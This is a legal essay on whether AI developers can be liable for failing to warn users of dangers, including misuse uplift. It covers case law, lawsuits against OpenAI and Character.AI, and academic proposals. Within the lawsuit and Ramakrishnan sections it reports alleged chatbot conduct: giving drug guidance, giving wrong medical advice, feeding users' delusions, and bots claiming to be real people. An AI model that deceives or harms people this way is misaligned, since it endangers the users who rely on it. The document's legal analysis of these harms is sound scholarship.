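# Failure to warn and general-purpose AI: developers' liability for dangerous uplift, and whether chat users would have heeded a warning

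## How a failure-to-warn claim works, and the boat case behind the presumption

In American product liability law, a product's maker can owe damages for an injury even though the product worked as designed. A failure-to-warn claim is a lawsuit on the ground that the product carried a danger ordinary users would not recognize, and that the maker knew or should have known of the danger but did not adequately warn them. The precedents cited in the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991) include cases about a dynamite fuse that came with no information on how fast it burned and a golf cart that tended to tip over in turns.

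In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person or their family has to show that a warning would have made a difference, which is hard to prove because the warning never existed. Many courts therefore presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning, unless the maker brings evidence to the contrary. Courts developed this rule, called the heeding presumption, for ordinary goods. Plaintiffs have now brought failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and it is an open question how much of the doctrine applies to a product that answers questions on nearly any subject, and whose maker may know that some of the answers could help a person do serious harm.

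*Pavlides v. Galveston Yacht Basin, Inc.* (1984), a case about a fishing boat, is a good introduction to the doctrine. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas, stated the presumption in a sentence or two and spent most of its opinion on what a plaintiff must establish first.

### The Robalo 236

On February 1, 1976, Sam Pavlides took four friends fishing in the Gulf of Mexico in his motorboat, a Robalo 236. They tied up at an oil rig, then moved to a second one. After about fifteen minutes there, Anthony Moustakelis noticed about an inch and a half of water in the stern. Pavlides told him not to worry, but the water kept rising. Pavlides tried the pump and the radio, but neither worked because water had flooded the batteries. The men accidentally cast off from the rig with only one engine running, and it soon died too. Moustakelis swam to the rig as the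 boat drifted past it. The other four drowned or vanished in the 56°F water.

Fishermen trusted the Robalo name. A Florida company had built the earlier models with foam in every empty space of the hull, which made them nearly unsinkable. The manufacturer AMF bought that company in the early 1970s and in 1974 brought out the Robalo 236, which had no foam in its bilge, the space between the boat's double bottoms. The bilge had a drain at the rear, below the waterline, closed with a plug. AMF's sales pamphlet listed the boat as "85 percent closed-cell foam." The true figure was about 25 percent, and a buyer would have had to cut the boat open to find that out.

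After the accident, the plaintiffs' expert took the plug out of Pavlides's boat and timed the flooding. The bilge took about 11 minutes to fill, and water appeared on deck only after that. Less than four minutes later the boat had filled and was leaning to starboard, and the four men on board could not stop it from capsizing. Anyone who lost the plug at sea would therefore have had about 11 minutes with almost no sign of trouble, then less than four minutes to work out why there was water on deck. An experienced sailor might have felt earlier that the boat was heavy. The boat had no bilge alarm or automatic pump. AMF added automatic pumps to the model very shortly after the deaths.

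The owner's manual contained nothing about the empty bilge or its drain, and its drawings showed the older foam-filled boats, on which the one hole below the waterline could safely be left open. Its only instruction for a boat with too much water in it was to open the upper drain plugs. The salesmen, who worked for a dealer, not AMF, had told Pavlides that the boat was unsinkable and that it would bail itself if he ran it forward. The men were trying to run it forward when they lost the rig.

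The four men's estates sued and lost at trial. The judge found no defect in the boat's design or manufacture, and thought the men had died because they did not follow instructions, first by failing to replace the plug and then by leaving the boat while it was still afloat. The judge also reasoned that a maker may assume people know how to use its product. The Fifth Circuit let the finding on design and manufacture stand but rejected the reasoning on warnings. So a boat that was well designed and built, and that met every government and industry standard, could still be defective because its manual lacked a warning.

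### What the estates had to prove

A plaintiff has to show that the maker knew or should have known about a danger, that the warning was missing or inadequate, and that the poor warning caused an injury. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), which California judges use to instruct juries, divides the claim into seven elements. Two of them are that the danger was substantial when someone used or misused the product "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way" and that ordinary consumers would not have recognized the danger. Including misuse matters a good deal for AI, because a maker can be liable even for a use it never intended, if it could reasonably have expected that use.

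There was strong evidence that AMF knew of the danger. Its own experts' testimony established that plugs could come out at sea, and AMF knew that losing one was a "severe hazard." It also knew that the 236, unlike its predecessors, did not bail itself. The law holds a maker to the standard of an expert in its field, and an expert would have foreseen the whole accident, from plug to bilge to batteries to pump to engines, even if nobody at AMF did. California courts state the same idea more strongly. In *Carlin*, a 1996 decision that the Judicial Council of California quotes, the state's supreme court required a maker to keep abreast of scientific discoveries and presumed that it knew their results, so a maker does not help its defense by declining to look for them.

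The trial judge also reasoned, against the estates, that any prudent boater knows not to run a boat with its bilge open to the sea. That is true, but the Fifth Circuit thought it was the wrong danger. The danger that killed the men was that a plug can slip out unnoticed and start a sequence that sinks the boat unless somebody stops it at once. A person could know that the plug belongs in the hole without suspecting any of this. Whether a danger looks obvious often depends on how broadly one describes it. The same dispute could easily arise over chat systems. Most people know that a chatbot can be wrong, but a given user may not know that it can give a fluent, detailed and wrong answer about how two particular drugs interact.

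#### The three-part test

An adequate warning, under the test that the Fifth Circuit took from a Texas case about a power-tool maker, has to do three things:

1. Its design must make it likely to catch the user's attention.
2. It must be understandable and give a fair indication of the specific risks.
3. Its intensity must match the magnitude of the danger.

A warning is judged by the impression its words would make on the average user. A company that sells only to experienced professionals may rely on what a reasonable professional knows. AMF sold the 236 to the general public, so it had to write for people with no special knowledge of boats.

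*Pavlides* mainly concerns the second requirement. If AMF had printed "keep the bilge drain plug in place" in large red letters on the first page, people would have seen and understood it, but the warning would still have failed because it doesn't explain what happens when the plug comes out by itself. The court relied on two of its own earlier decisions. In one, insulation workers had read that inhaling asbestos dust "may be harmful," but the warning did not mention asbestosis or cancer. In the other, the maker of a hog cholera vaccine had told farmers to give it only to "healthy hogs," without telling them that the vaccine could give their animals cholera.

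The California Supreme Court pointed out in passing a further problem with general cautions. If any warning were enough to defeat a claim, makers would protect themselves with warnings so broad that they would be practically useless. A small-print notice under a chat window that the system can make mistakes is plainly open to this objection.

#### Causation and the presumption

Even if the plaintiff shows all of this, the maker can argue that a warning would have changed nothing. A California appeals court said, in a case that the Judicial Council of California cites, that a defendant is not liable if the injury would have happened even with adequate warnings. This requirement is called but-for causation.

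The estates argued that AMF had a duty to test the boat and discover its tendency to capsize. This argument failed because the trial judge had found, and nobody had challenged the finding, that the boat was not capsizing when the men left it. A warning about capsizing could not have saved them, so the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether AMF owed one. For a failure-to-warn claim to succeed, the danger that the maker left out has to be the one that caused the harm.

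The court relied on the presumption for the flooding bilge. Where warnings are inadequate, the law presumes that the user would have read adequate ones and "acted to minimize the risk" to himself, so the failure to warn counts as a cause of the accident unless there is evidence to the contrary. In a footnote, the court suggested that Pavlides might not have bought a 236 at all, or might have fitted an alarm or an automatic pump. He could have done any of these on land, weeks or months earlier, with time to think. The presumption can therefore apply even if five frightened men would not have remembered the manual as their boat flooded. But it requires a user who wants to avoid the danger and has some way of doing so. Courts have since varied and criticized the rule.

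The court gave two reasons for having a duty to warn. A warning costs the maker little and can prevent severe losses by letting users avert the harm. Regardless of those savings, users also have a right to decide for themselves whether to run a risk. Both reasons apply in the boat case, because the person who reads the warning is also the person who might drown. The second reason doesn't extend to cases where a user endangers a stranger, because the stranger never had a choice and the user has no right to choose on the stranger's behalf.

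The court held that AMF's printed material was legally insufficient as a warning and that the estates had met their initial burden of proof, but it did not find AMF liable. It reversed the judgment and sent the case back. The trial judge was to consider first whether AMF could prove that Sam Pavlides already knew of the specific danger, then whether the failure to warn had caused the accident, and finally whether the men were partly at fault, which would reduce the damages but not bar them. The presumption was a rule for the trial judge to apply, and no court had yet found as a fact that Pavlides would have heeded a warning.

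The decision also binds fewer courts than its fame might suggest. The men died more than three miles from shore, so federal maritime law governed the case. The Fifth Circuit noted that maritime law followed the Texas rule on warnings, but each state's courts make their own law on the subject. A court in California or Ohio may find the opinion persuasive but does not have to follow it.

### The rule in the two Restatements

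The limited unity among state laws comes largely from the Restatements, summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Restatements are not binding until a court adopts them, but courts often do. According to the CALI casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, the vast majority of states have adopted § 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965. That section makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care.

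The rule on warnings is in comment j, a note to that section. The Ohio Supreme Court quoted most of it in *Crislip v. TCH Liquidating Co* (1990), a case about carbon monoxide poisoning from a furnace. Under the comment, a seller may have to give directions or a warning to keep a product from being unreasonably dangerous. The seller may assume that people with common allergies, for example to eggs or strawberries, know about them. But the seller must warn of an ingredient if many people are allergic to it, its danger is not generally known, and the seller knows of the danger or would know with reasonable skill and foresight. Once there is a warning, "the seller may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded," and a product that is safe for those who follow the warning is not defective.

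That last sentence protects sellers who gave a warning. The presumption in *Pavlides* applies the same assumption in favor of users whose seller failed to warn them.

The American Law Institute followed in 1998 with the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which it describes as superseding § 402A. It sorts defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. Under § 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and if "the omission of the instructions or warnings renders the product not reasonably safe." This leaves the jury a lot of room to decide what was foreseeable and what was reasonable. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls this definition less clear than the one for design defects and supports a proposal by two scholars, Henderson and Twerski, who want plaintiffs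 to put forward a "reasonable alternative warning." Their proposal would be a serious obstacle to claims about AI, because writing the warning a chat system should have shown is much harder than complaining that it lacked a proper one.

### Strict liability and negligence

Plaintiffs usually plead failure to warn twice, once in strict liability and once in negligence. For the negligence claim, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable manufacturer in the same circumstances would have given the warning. The strict liability instruction requires only that the risk was known or knowable and that the warning was inadequate.

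The California Supreme Court explained when the choice between negligence and strict liability could change the result. A maker's own tests might show no danger even though the scientific community has found one, and the maker might reasonably trust those tests and decide not to warn. It may defeat a negligence claim, but it loses in strict liability because the danger was known to science and the reasonableness of its silence is "immaterial." An AI developer could be in the same position if its internal tests showed that a model gave no real help with some dangerous task but the relevant scientists generally accepted that it did.

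But strict liability has a limit, which was the issue in *Anderson*. Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976 and blamed his lung disease on asbestos. The manufacturers wanted to show that nobody could have known during those years that their products were dangerous at the concentrations involved. Anderson's lawyers replied that such evidence was irrelevant in strict liability. The court sided with the manufacturers because nobody can warn of an unknowable danger, and holding otherwise would make every manufacturer the insurer of its customers.

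Negligence and strict liability claims begin to look alike once both require knowledge. Justice Stanley Mosk, writing separately in *Anderson*, thought the distinction was often "without a substantial difference" in practice. The year before, the Ohio Supreme Court had gone further and held that the standard in a warnings case is the same for both claims. It still distinguished them on the plaintiff's own carelessness, which in Ohio at that time could reduce or defeat a negligence claim but had no effect on a strict liability claim. Mosk seems right about the ordinary case, because a company that knows of a serious danger and can describe it in a sentence will rarely have a reasonable excuse for not doing so.

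Whether a claim is labelled strict liability or negligence may matter more for software than it did for asbestos, because strict liability of this kind covers only products and it is disputed whether an AI model is one. A negligence claim can proceed either way. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone, including AI companies, already owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk.

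### General-purpose models and uplift

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task. The company that trains and releases the model is its developer. A company that builds a product or service on somebody else's model, such as a pharmacy chain with a question-answering assistant, is a deployer. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. The relationship between developer and deployer resembles the one between AMF and the boat dealer, where the Fifth Circuit refused to count what the salesmen said as part of AMF's warning.

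A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. In the boat case, the automatic pump that AMF fitted too late was a safeguard, while the page missing from the manual was a warning. A claim that a company should have installed a pump or a filter concerns design or general carelessness, whereas a failure-to-warn claim concerns a missing warning.

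Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something dangerous that comes from using a model, compared with the other means that the person has. The comparison is the important part. Imagine that 2 in 100 people who attempt some dangerous project with textbooks and a search engine succeed, and that with a model 5 in 100 do. The model assisted all five, but the uplift is three. If the two would have managed anyway, three of every five successes depend on the model, and a court that hears only that an attacker succeeded with the model's help could say that the model more likely than not made the difference. Had the second figure been 3 in 100, only one success in three would depend on the model, and the same inference would fail. (The numbers are invented.)

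van der Merwe and colleagues give an example with this structure. A company releases a model without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards, and a bad actor uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. He could not have done this without access to the model, or if the model had had effective safeguards. They consider it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law.

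That may well be correct, but neither comparison in the example involves a warning. Even a large uplift shows only that the model made a difference. A plaintiff who alleges failure to warn has to show that a properly placed warning would have led somebody to act differently. Whether that is believable depends heavily on who was using the model.

### Mistaken, distressed and malicious users

The mistaken user misjudges a risk, for example by trusting a wrong answer about drug doses. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* describes a suit by the parents of a teenager who had asked ChatGPT about drugs. They allege that earlier versions sometimes refused such questions while a later model, GPT-4o, gave him more direct guidance, and failure to warn is one of their claims. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a suit by a Florida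 pastor, who alleges that wrong medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. These users most resemble Sam Pavlides because, by the plaintiffs' accounts, they wanted to stay safe but lacked a fact they needed.

The distressed user is in a mental health crisis and comes to harm during or after conversations with a model. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, plead failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. Even if he received that many cautionary messages, the two sides may be arguing about different things, because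 advice to call a crisis line concerns the person's state and the duty in the boat case was to describe the product's dangers.

The malicious user deliberately uses a model to injure others. Two shootings have led to suits. After the first, at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman brought a claim that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. The second, at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, left eight victims dead. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police about the alleged shooter,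 which OpenAI denies. That allegation is about warning the police of a dangerous customer, whereas the presumption in *Pavlides* concerns only what customers would do if warned about a dangerous product.

Real cases will not always fit under one heading. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user in crisis, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have brought failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI. Adams was a bystander, and no message on her son's screen was addressed to her.

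No court appears to have decided a failure-to-warn claim against OpenAI by early December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a group of the death cases now before a San Francisco court. In April a federal judge let one of the Soelberg suits proceed alongside a similar case in state court. Courthouse News reported that the ruling depended on whether two courts should hear overlapping claims at once. The latest order in the Tumbler Ridge litigation is a federal judge's ruling on evidence, which requires OpenAI to release the shooter's conversations without most of the redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

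## Whether an AI model counts as a product

In American law, a maker is strictly liable for a missing warning only if what it sold was a product. A customer injured by a service, such as medical treatment, accounting or dance lessons, has to prove carelessness. Nobody needed to argue about whether the Robalo 236 was a product, but with a chat system this is often one of the first disputes in the case, because a developer that wins it defeats the strict liability claims before the court considers what a warning should have said.

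The Restatements describe products mainly as physical objects. The 1965 version gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The 1998 version defines a product as tangible property that is distributed commercially, but also includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. A general-purpose model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which most users never receive. They type into an app, and the developer's computers send back text. A developer can therefore argue that it is providing a service. It can also argue that whatever hurt the user was information, which courts have mostly refused to treat as a product.

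The argument about services is the weaker of the two. The law professor Catherine Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts exempted services mainly to protect professionals such as doctors and engineers, whose work depends on individual judgment. Nobody at OpenAI exercises judgment over a particular answer. The 1998 Restatement also uses a distinction from the law of sales, under which mass-marketed software is a good and custom software is a service. ChatGPT looks like a product on that view because it starts out the same for everybody, though a model trained further on one law firm's files for that firm's use might be a service.

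The argument about information has a much better pedigree.

### The mushroom guide

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the American publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They had consulted the book, then picked and eaten wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them.

In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished between a book as a physical object, which may be a product, and the ideas in it, which are not. On this approach, a cookbook is defective if its ink is poisonous but not if one of its recipes is. Other courts had held the makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable for errors. The Ninth Circuit distinguished those cases on the ground that a pilot uses a chart directly, as he would a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use a chart.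 It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. According to Sharkey, courts that followed *Winter* later rejected claims about travel guides, nursing textbooks, magazine articles and diet books.

A chat system fits neither comparison well, because it is software that people consult like a book. Sharkey reports that an AI system has already put someone in the hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and she doubts that such a case should depend on whether the output was more like a chart or more like a book about charts. The distinction seems weak when an app names a mushroom from a photograph, but it makes more sense when someone asks a chatbot how to tell edible species from poisonous ones and then judges a mushroom in the woods for themselves.

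The plaintiffs in *Winter* also argued that the publisher should have warned readers that the book was incomplete, or that nobody at Putnam had checked it. The court rejected this argument because a publisher could not know which warnings a book needed without investigating its contents, which the court had just held publishers have no duty to do. So treating the text as information defeated the negligence claim as well as the strict liability claim.

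A developer would have trouble relying on this part of the ruling. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. A developer trains the model that writes the answers, tests it before release and often knows a lot about its failures. The developer resembles an author more than a distributor, and *Winter* did not concern an author's liability.

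### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had believed the characters were real and had become dependent on one modeled on a *Game of Thrones* heroine.

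In May 2025 the court ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. The court dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go forward.

The court acknowledged that, under the line of cases that includes *Winter*, ideas, images, information and words are generally not products. But it also relied on a Florida decision in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the ride-hailing company's app distracted drivers. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it conveyed. Garcia made both kinds of complaint. She objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check ages, had no way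 to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The court held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that her claims arise from defects in the app, rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app."

The court reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects." Taken literally, this would erase the distinction between the app and what it says, since no chatbot can say anything harmful without software that permits it. A later court will probably have to draw the line more carefully, and failure-to-warn claims will be among the hard cases. If a company doesn't tell parents that its characters are built to seem human and that children get attached to them, the complaint is about the app. But a user who follows a model's wrong drug dose is hurt by relying on a false statement,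 much like the readers of the mushroom guide. Dangerous uplift is even harder to treat as a defect in the app, because the instructions may be entirely correct and the danger lies in the information itself. *Garcia* gives plaintiffs some support for describing any of these as a failure to warn of the software's tendencies, but the support is weakest for uplift.

The ruling on speech was equally limited. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' output. The court agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor assert those of her young male customers. But it was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language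 model are expressive.

The court's discussion of failure to warn takes up barely two pages. The defendants argued that the claim should fail because the complaint did not allege that Garcia had monitored her son's use of technology, used parental controls or routinely read software warnings. The court accepted that a plaintiff who ignores a label, or who already knows of the danger, cannot show that the missing warning caused the injury. But it knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff "to plead a history of heeding warnings." It found it sufficient that Garcia had alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

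The mother alleges that she would have heeded a warning. This helps her case, because it is much easier to believe that a worried parent would heed a warning than that a boy who thinks he is in love with the character would. The court decided only that she could try to prove her allegation. It did not apply a heeding presumption or decide whether any particular warning would have been adequate.

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, leaving 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the settlement included Google and the two founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) found no admission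 of liability in the filings. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the order, and no other court has to follow it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman had warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope." The settlement doesn't show whether he was right, because defendants settle for many reasons other than the strength of a ruling.

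### Sharkey's case for products and Ramakrishnan's for negligence

Sharkey points out that product liability has repeatedly grown to deal with new technology, and she would stop asking whether software is tangible enough to count as a product. When cars became common in the early 20th century, courts let injured people sue manufacturers they had not bought from directly. In the middle of the century, as mass production put factories out of the public's sight, courts adopted strict liability because manufacturers can test their goods and spread losses through prices, while victims struggle to prove what went wrong inside a plant. She thinks all of this applies to widely distributed AI, where a single piece of software can harm people on an enormous scale.

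For unclear cases, she suggests asking who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. That will usually be the developer, at least when the danger lies in a part of the model that customers can't inspect. She also likes that product law can impose duties after a sale. Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller who learns of a substantial risk may have to warn existing customers, so a developer could not test a model once, release it and stop monitoring it.

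One of Sharkey's precedents gives her argument only limited support. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case like *Pavlides*, the Supreme Court held that a maker of bare-metal equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn, or build in safeguards, once it learns that customers are retraining it to produce illegal images. But the rule in *DeVries* covers equipment that requires the dangerous part to work as intended, and an image generator works as intended without that retraining.

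There is also a serious argument against Sharkey's view that an AI model is a product. In litigation against social media companies, a California state court held that product law presumes "a static thing," and that experiences of a social media platform vary too much from person to person. Experiences of a chat system vary even more. Sharkey replies that the underlying code is the same for everyone. That reply is fair for a defect throughout the model, such as a habit of agreeing with users, but less convincing for a single bad answer that nobody else received.

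Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, prefers to build the law of AI on negligence. He accepts that courts may reasonably call models products, and he is open to strict liability for egregious behavior, such as a model that encourages a user's plainly psychotic delusions. His claim is that product liability cannot do the job alone, because it applies only to somebody who sells or commercially distributes a product. He works through several settings in which a developer could cause great harm without doing either:

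- **Open-weight release.** A developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. If it does so for commercial advantage, a court might call this commercial distribution. If it has no such motive, product law almost certainly does not apply.
- **Private access.** A developer considers a model too dangerous to release and gives a copy to an outside tester without checking the tester properly. An insider there steals the model and misuses it.
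- **Internal deployment.** A developer uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent on message boards. The model feeds a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother.
- **Storage and transfer.** A thief takes the weights from a developer that guarded them badly, or intercepts them on their way to a government laboratory.

Courts could stretch product law to cover these cases, but Ramakrishnan sees a drawback, because product law holds everyone in the chain of distribution liable for a defect. If a free release counted as distribution, a hobbyist who downloaded the model and put it in a free app would be strictly liable alongside the developer. Under negligence law, each would be liable only if they had failed to take reasonable care.

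Ramakrishnan also thinks that the word "product" leads juries to focus on the wrong things. California's instruction on design defects asks jurors to weigh a design against a safer alternative, but developers do not design a model's weights in the ordinary sense, because the weights result from training. The real complaint may be that the company tested too little, or that its staff failed to notice somebody misusing the model. Product law also tends to judge danger by what the customer would expect. Ramakrishnan cites a suit by people injured when a criminal turned fertilizer into a bomb. It failed because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect, even though the victims were not farmers.

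This last objection matters a great deal for uplift, where the customer may be the attacker. But the two scholars disagree less about warnings than about product law in general. Sharkey herself notes that most courts already judge failure-to-warn claims by a standard of reasonableness, which is close to negligence. Several of Ramakrishnan's settings are also poor cases for a warning claim under any legal theory, since a company can't usefully attach a warning to weights it doesn't know are about to be stolen. Open-weight release and private access are different because in both, someone receives the model and could be told what it can do.

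### What remains if a model is not a product

A plaintiff who loses on product status can still plead negligence, and the claim may look much the same to a jury. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected Garcia's argument that the company had a special relationship with her son, because it never had custody of him. But under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must either reduce it or make sure others take sufficient precautions. The court held that releasing Character.AI to the public with the knowledge alleged in the complaint could create such a duty. It also let Garcia sue under a state law against deceptive practices, because many of the characters insisted that they were real people.

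The California litigation over social media shows that a failure-to-warn claim can succeed in negligence even when a court has ruled that the platform is not a product. Ramakrishnan notes that in 2023 the state court ruled that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to proceed. The first trial concerned a woman known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that on March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube to blame for her depression and anxiety. Good Morning America (2026) reported that the jurors answered "Yes" to every question about negligence and failure to warn, each time by ten votes to two. They assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’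 Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports an award of $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

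A second Los Angeles trial, which would have tested whether another jury agreed, ended during jury selection in early November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with two plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Alphabet, Meta and TikTok had already settled, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. The federal trial over claims that Meta hid the harms of social media also produced no verdict on warnings. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states.

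The Los Angeles trials have produced one verdict on failure to warn. It is on appeal, and a jury's verdict sets no precedent. Still, it is good evidence that a plaintiff can win on a missing warning about software even when the court has refused to call the software a product. It is less useful for predicting how a jury would decide a case about one conversation, because Kaley's case was about years of use and features that kept her coming back.

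If an AI model is not a product, the main disadvantage for the plaintiff is that defendants have more ways to avoid liability. A developer could defend its failure to warn by showing that its own tests were reasonable, even if scientists elsewhere knew of the danger. A deployer that passed along someone else's defective model would be liable only for its own carelessness. A judge could also decide, as in *Winter*, that the defendant owed no duty. The heeding presumption could still apply, since Ramakrishnan describes it as one of several ways courts make causation easier to prove in negligence cases.

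### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two defenses could defeat either kind of claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a website is usually not liable for its users' posts. The statute does not protect a company from claims about information it created or developed, even in part.

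Section 230 would seem not to protect a model's answer, because the developer's system composes it, even though the user supplies the question and the training data came from millions of other people. A developer would have the strongest case for protection if a chatbot searched the web and quoted a page word for word, and the weakest if it wrote a long, original answer with no identifiable source. The *Garcia* order does not mention Section 230, so it gives no guidance on where courts will draw the line between these cases.

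Section 230 does not always bar a failure-to-warn claim, even when the claim involves other people's content. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the owner of a networking site for models allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women whom they then drugged and raped. The Ninth Circuit let a victim sue for failure to warn, because the company could have warned its users without removing or editing anybody's posts. The exception is narrow, however. In 2025 the same court held that Section 230 barred failure-to-warn and other claims against the dating app Grindr by a plaintiff who, as a minor, had been assaulted by adults he met there.

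The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle for claims about a model's own words. The *Garcia* court avoided it by declining to say whether output is speech, but its reasons are open to attack. The court accepted that listeners have rights of their own, whoever the speaker is, but then drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that hands decisions to an AI tool has made any expressive choice. That question concerns the speaker, but a person who asks a chatbot about the history of Poland has an interest in receiving the answer even if nobody at the company chose the words.

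If a model's output is speech, liability for it depends largely on how courts treat instructions. The leading case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual that Paladin sold by mail. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, because detailed instructions for a crime can be part of the crime even when they are printed.

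*Rice* therefore defeats the simplest version of the defense, that information can never lead to liability. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use its books to plan and carry out murders for hire. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with such crimes has nothing like that intent. A failure-to-warn claim rests instead on what the maker knew or should have known, and the Fourth Circuit cautioned that the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability where a publisher merely knew or could foresee that somebody would misuse the information.

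Plaintiffs' one good reply is that a warning claim asks the company only to add facts about its own product, not to suppress any answer. The Supreme Court has given governments fairly wide room to require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell. This argument is strongest when the missing warning would have plainly stated a known limitation, and weaker when the plaintiff's real complaint is that the model answered at all.

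### Statutes and bills that would settle the question

Legislators can declare that software is a product, and the European Union has done so. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, expressly includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The preamble names AI systems. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which leaves a gap much like the one Ramakrishnan finds in American law.

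Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions and warnings, its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive provides several presumptions, all of which the company may rebut:

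- A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
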